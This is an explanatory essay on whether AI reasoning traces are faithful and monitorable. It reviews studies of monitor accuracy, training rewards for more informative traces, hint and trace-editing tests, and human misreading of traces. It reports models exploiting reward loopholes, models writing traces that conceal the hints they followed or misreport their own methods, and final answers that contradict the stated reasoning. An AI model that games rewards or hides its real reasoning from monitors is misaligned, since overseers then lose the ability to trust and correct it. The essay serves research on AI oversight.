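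When misconduct is rare, a trace can also be useful without improving a monitor's accuracy. Suppose the chance of cheating is 2% after half of a model's traces and 30% after the other half. Cheating is never the more likely outcome, so an ideal monitor always guesses "no" and is right 84% of the time with or without the trace, which makes the uplift zero. But the trace carries 0.12 bits of information about cheating, and someone with time to inspect only some of the programs would find much more cheating by choosing those with the riskier kind of trace.

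A real monitor has neither the true probabilities nor unlimited computing power. Anwar and colleagues show that its accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε), where ε is the average extra loss from its wrong probabilities for T. This extra loss is at most the sum of two parts:

- The information gap is the monitor's extra loss when it predicts the output from the question and the trace. A reader who doesn't know that "so" stands for 0 has a large information gap.
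- The elicitation error is its extra loss when it judges T from the question and the output. A monitor that can't recognise cheating in a finished program has a large elicitation error.

If the information gap and the elicitation error are each 0.01 nats, the monitor's accuracy is at most 0.2 below the ideal. A model that monitors its own traces has no information gap, because it has the right probabilities for its own output, but it can still misjudge that output. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which have little ability to hide messages in ordinary text.

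Their theory applies to properties of the output. They say it is unclear whether the theory extends to properties of the computation or of the model itself, which include faithfulness.

### Training models to write more informative traces

I(O;Z|Q) does not require anyone to decide in advance which property to monitor, so Anwar and colleagues also used it as a training reward. For each question, a model writes 16 traces, each followed by an output. The reward for an output o with trace z compares its probability after that trace with its average probability after all 16:

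log P(o|q,z) − log(average of P(o|q,z′) over the 16 traces z′)

An output scores zero if it is equally likely after every trace, and log 16, or 4 bits, if it is possible only after its own trace. Training uses this score divided by the output's length.

The paper's experiments trained small models on programming, mathematics and translating theorems into a formal language, with a loophole in each task's reward. In two of the three tasks, traces became less informative and monitors less accurate, even though nothing in training rewarded this. Rewarding the model for a favourable verdict from the monitor made the problem worse in all three. With the information reward added, monitors generally did better and the models cheated less. The paper describes monitor accuracy as high in all three tasks, but its appendix shows that the monitor was right only about half the time on formal translation.

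Copying the output into the trace would also earn this reward, but copying doesn't seem to explain the results. Removing copied passages changed the monitors' accuracy by less than two percentage points.

In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues use the reward in a separate training stage, after other training has made traces less informative. They add a term that limits changes in the outputs that follow a given trace, to discourage the model from inventing a private code. According to the abstract, this recovered "most or all" of the lost monitorability in three test cases. The figures are lower for a model whose traces had been shortened by training. Starting from the version with the most shortened traces, and with the looser of two limits on changes in the outputs, the added stage recovered 56% of the loss on one benchmark, 42% on another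 and 24% on a third, as judged by a language model.

The paper also includes a toy model of how such training affects a language model that cheats without writing about it. Training can make the trace more informative through revelation, where the model still cheats but describes the cheating in its trace, or through replacement, where it switches to ordinary reasoning followed by an honest program. The reward doesn't inherently favor either outcome.

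Suppose 90% of a model's programs cheat, 10% are honest and no trace mentions cheating. A simple label for whether the trace mentions cheating then carries 0 bits about the program. After complete revelation, it carries 0.47 bits. After complete replacement, every program is honest and the label is back to 0 bits, as with any output that never varies. High mutual information is therefore no sign of good behaviour. (The training reward is calculated from the full text rather than from two labels, so it can still distinguish between honest programs.)

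In a programming experiment, *Monitorability Is Trainable* found that retraining mostly changed which traces the model wrote. The original model wrote correct programs 12% of the time after its own traces but 48% of the time after the retrained model's traces, and the retrained model did no better with those same traces. The traces therefore strongly influenced the programs.

### Editing traces and planting hints

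Most tests of faithfulness change either the trace or the question. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered finished traces, for example by replacing them with filler, and checked whether the model's answer changed. Barez and colleagues cite an example from this work in which a model still answered that the square root of 144 is 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was removed from its trace.

That result shows that the model didn't need the step, probably because it had memorized the fact. It doesn't show that the step was false or that the model made no use of it in the original run. Barez and colleagues point out that a network can often reach a result by several routes, so blocking one may change nothing. They also note that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change because the text is strange rather than because the step mattered.

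Hint tests change the prompt instead of editing the trace. Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the examples in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations justified the chosen answers and never mentioned the pattern.

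Chen and colleagues (2025) put an answer into the prompt as a hint. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that the rate depends heavily on the test as well as the model.

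A 2026 test in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, based on a method by Du and colleagues, measures how much a trace influences the answer without editing the trace or requiring a hint. The researchers sample a trace and record its final answer. They then cut the trace off at every eighth sentence, let the model continue many times from each cut, and count how often it reaches the same answer. They call a stretch of text consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changed the probability of that answer by more than 10 percentage points.

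| Model and questions | Traces with a consequential stretch |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, graduate-level science | 42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, everyday ethical judgments | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, the same judgments with a cue favouring answer B | 24% |

After training with the information reward, the shares for ethical judgments rose to 18% without the cue and 32% with it. But the traces also became about twice as long, so each had more chances to contain a consequential stretch.

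The reasoning in the other traces may still have affected the answer. The science test used only 32 continuations per cut, so a stretch that moves the answer's probability from below 50% to above it has to shift the observed rate by about 30 percentage points to count. The test therefore misses moderate effects and gradual shifts. Some probe results also suggest that a model may be nearly certain of its answer from the start, in which case no later step can make that answer much more likely.

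Sometimes the output contradicts the written reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* collects such cases from developers' own reports. In a competition problem, Claude Opus 4.5 derived the fraction 27903/32768 and then wrote that 27903 + 32768 = 237. The sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the problem, and Anthropic suspects the model had memorised it. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 in one problem and then answered 48, the answer that training rewarded.

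OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes final responses that promised further work the model couldn't do, although the model had often planned in its traces to avoid such promises. Each estimate of how well the traces predicted this behaviour is based on only two to five responses. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. Lower monitorability means that the traces are less reliable evidence of some property of the output, but they may still describe the computation as accurately as before.

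### Does leaving out a hint make a trace unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue from hint tests that traces are often rationalisations of answers that have other causes. They think this is partly because a transformer computes along many paths at once, while a text can present only one sequence of steps. They also cite the finding that models can learn roughly as well from corrupted traces as from correct ones.

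In another of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it had found the sum, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. This is evidence that models can misreport their own methods. But the model wrote the description after answering and had not used it to reach the sum, so the example provides little evidence about reasoning traces.

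Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues. They argue that any verbal account must compress a widely distributed computation, so a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They tested this on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using questions that contained different kinds of hints. One was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, another was hidden in formatting data, and a third marked the option with black squares. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its trace did not mention the hint in at least 80% of cases.

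They then applied two other tests to those traces. Replacing the whole trace with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. In the other test, they trained the model to forget one step at a time and had it answer without a trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

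Both tests count a trace as faithful if the answer depends on it or on one of its steps, but this doesn't establish that the trace gives the real reasons for the answer. The hiring model described earlier would pass the ellipsis test about half the time, because without its trace it would have to pick a candidate again. The forgetting test also becomes easier to pass as a trace gets longer, since a single influential step is enough.

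Their third argument is that a model may mention the hint if it gets more attempts. They sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's remark, this probability reached almost 90% at k = 16 for gemma-3-4b but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. For the other kinds of hint, more attempts hardly raised it. Zaman and Srivastava regard the rise as a sign that the traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because they would expect no improvement from an unfaithful model.

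But this probability rises with k if a model ever mentions the hint. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A model that omits the hint from 87% of its traces would produce the same result. The experiment shows that the small gemma model can mention the professor's remark, but a user normally sees only one trace.

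Zaman and Srivastava's causal mediation analysis is more relevant to the dispute. It separates the effect a hint has through the trace from its effect by other routes. They report that part of a hint's influence can pass through a trace that never mentions it. For example, the hint may lead the model to write arguments for option C, which then lead it to choose C. The trace would then have helped produce the answer.

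Whether a trace that omits a critical cause of the answer is faithful depends on the definition. The omission makes it fail the completeness criterion of Barez and colleagues. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* requires the question to influence the output through the trace, and a trace with this omission can at least partly meet that condition.

Information measures show what a reader loses when the trace omits a hint. Suppose a hint names one of four options at random, the model always follows it, and the trace contains an argument for that option but no mention of the hint. A reader who knows there was a hint can tell from the trace which option it named, so the trace carries 2 bits about the hint's content. But if, without a hint, the model chooses each option equally often and gives the same kinds of argument, the trace carries 0 bits about whether there was a hint, which is what a person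 checking for outside influence needs to know.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace need not describe every internal operation, and they recommend using traces for communication and monitoring. They acknowledge that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, though they consider any notable amount of it dangerous. They also acknowledge that a model could always mention hints and still be wrong about everything else.

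Barez and colleagues have the better case on the narrower question of why a model chose an answer. If removing the hint would change the answer, a trace that contains only other reasons does not adequately explain the choice, even if those reasons helped to produce it. But the omission doesn't show that the rest of the trace is false or useless, and Zaman and Srivastava are right that many hint tests have been interpreted as if it did.

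The more people rely on traces, the more it matters whether the traces are accurate. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. The share was 40% among medical papers, though there were only 35.

### How people interpret the steps

Readers may also misjudge how the steps of a trace are connected. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, studied traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for GSM8K problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence, always taking the most probable token. If the new sentence had a different meaning, they concluded that the original had depended on the removed one.

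Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed part of a trace, marked a target sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences it depended on. Participants could also see what the model wrote instead when that sentence was missing. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was correct only about 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42% and the introduction 40%). Neither education nor experience with AI made a difference.

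An example from the study suggests why the task was so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the problem asks how many metres he runs in a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". A more natural choice would be the earlier sentence that restates the problem and includes the 60 metres.

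The removed sentence affected what the model wrote next, but probably not the calculation. The length of a sprint still appeared in the problem and in the restatement, and the model could have used it a sentence later. Because the model always output the most probable token, even a small change in probabilities could produce a different sentence. The participants may therefore have been looking for logical connections, while the test measured influence on the next sentence.

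The study is still good evidence that people can't tell by reading what leads a model from one sentence to the next. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, this contributes to the information gap. The study is weaker evidence that people misunderstand how the model reaches its answers, because both models solved all of the problems and it didn't test whether removing a sentence would have changed the final answer.
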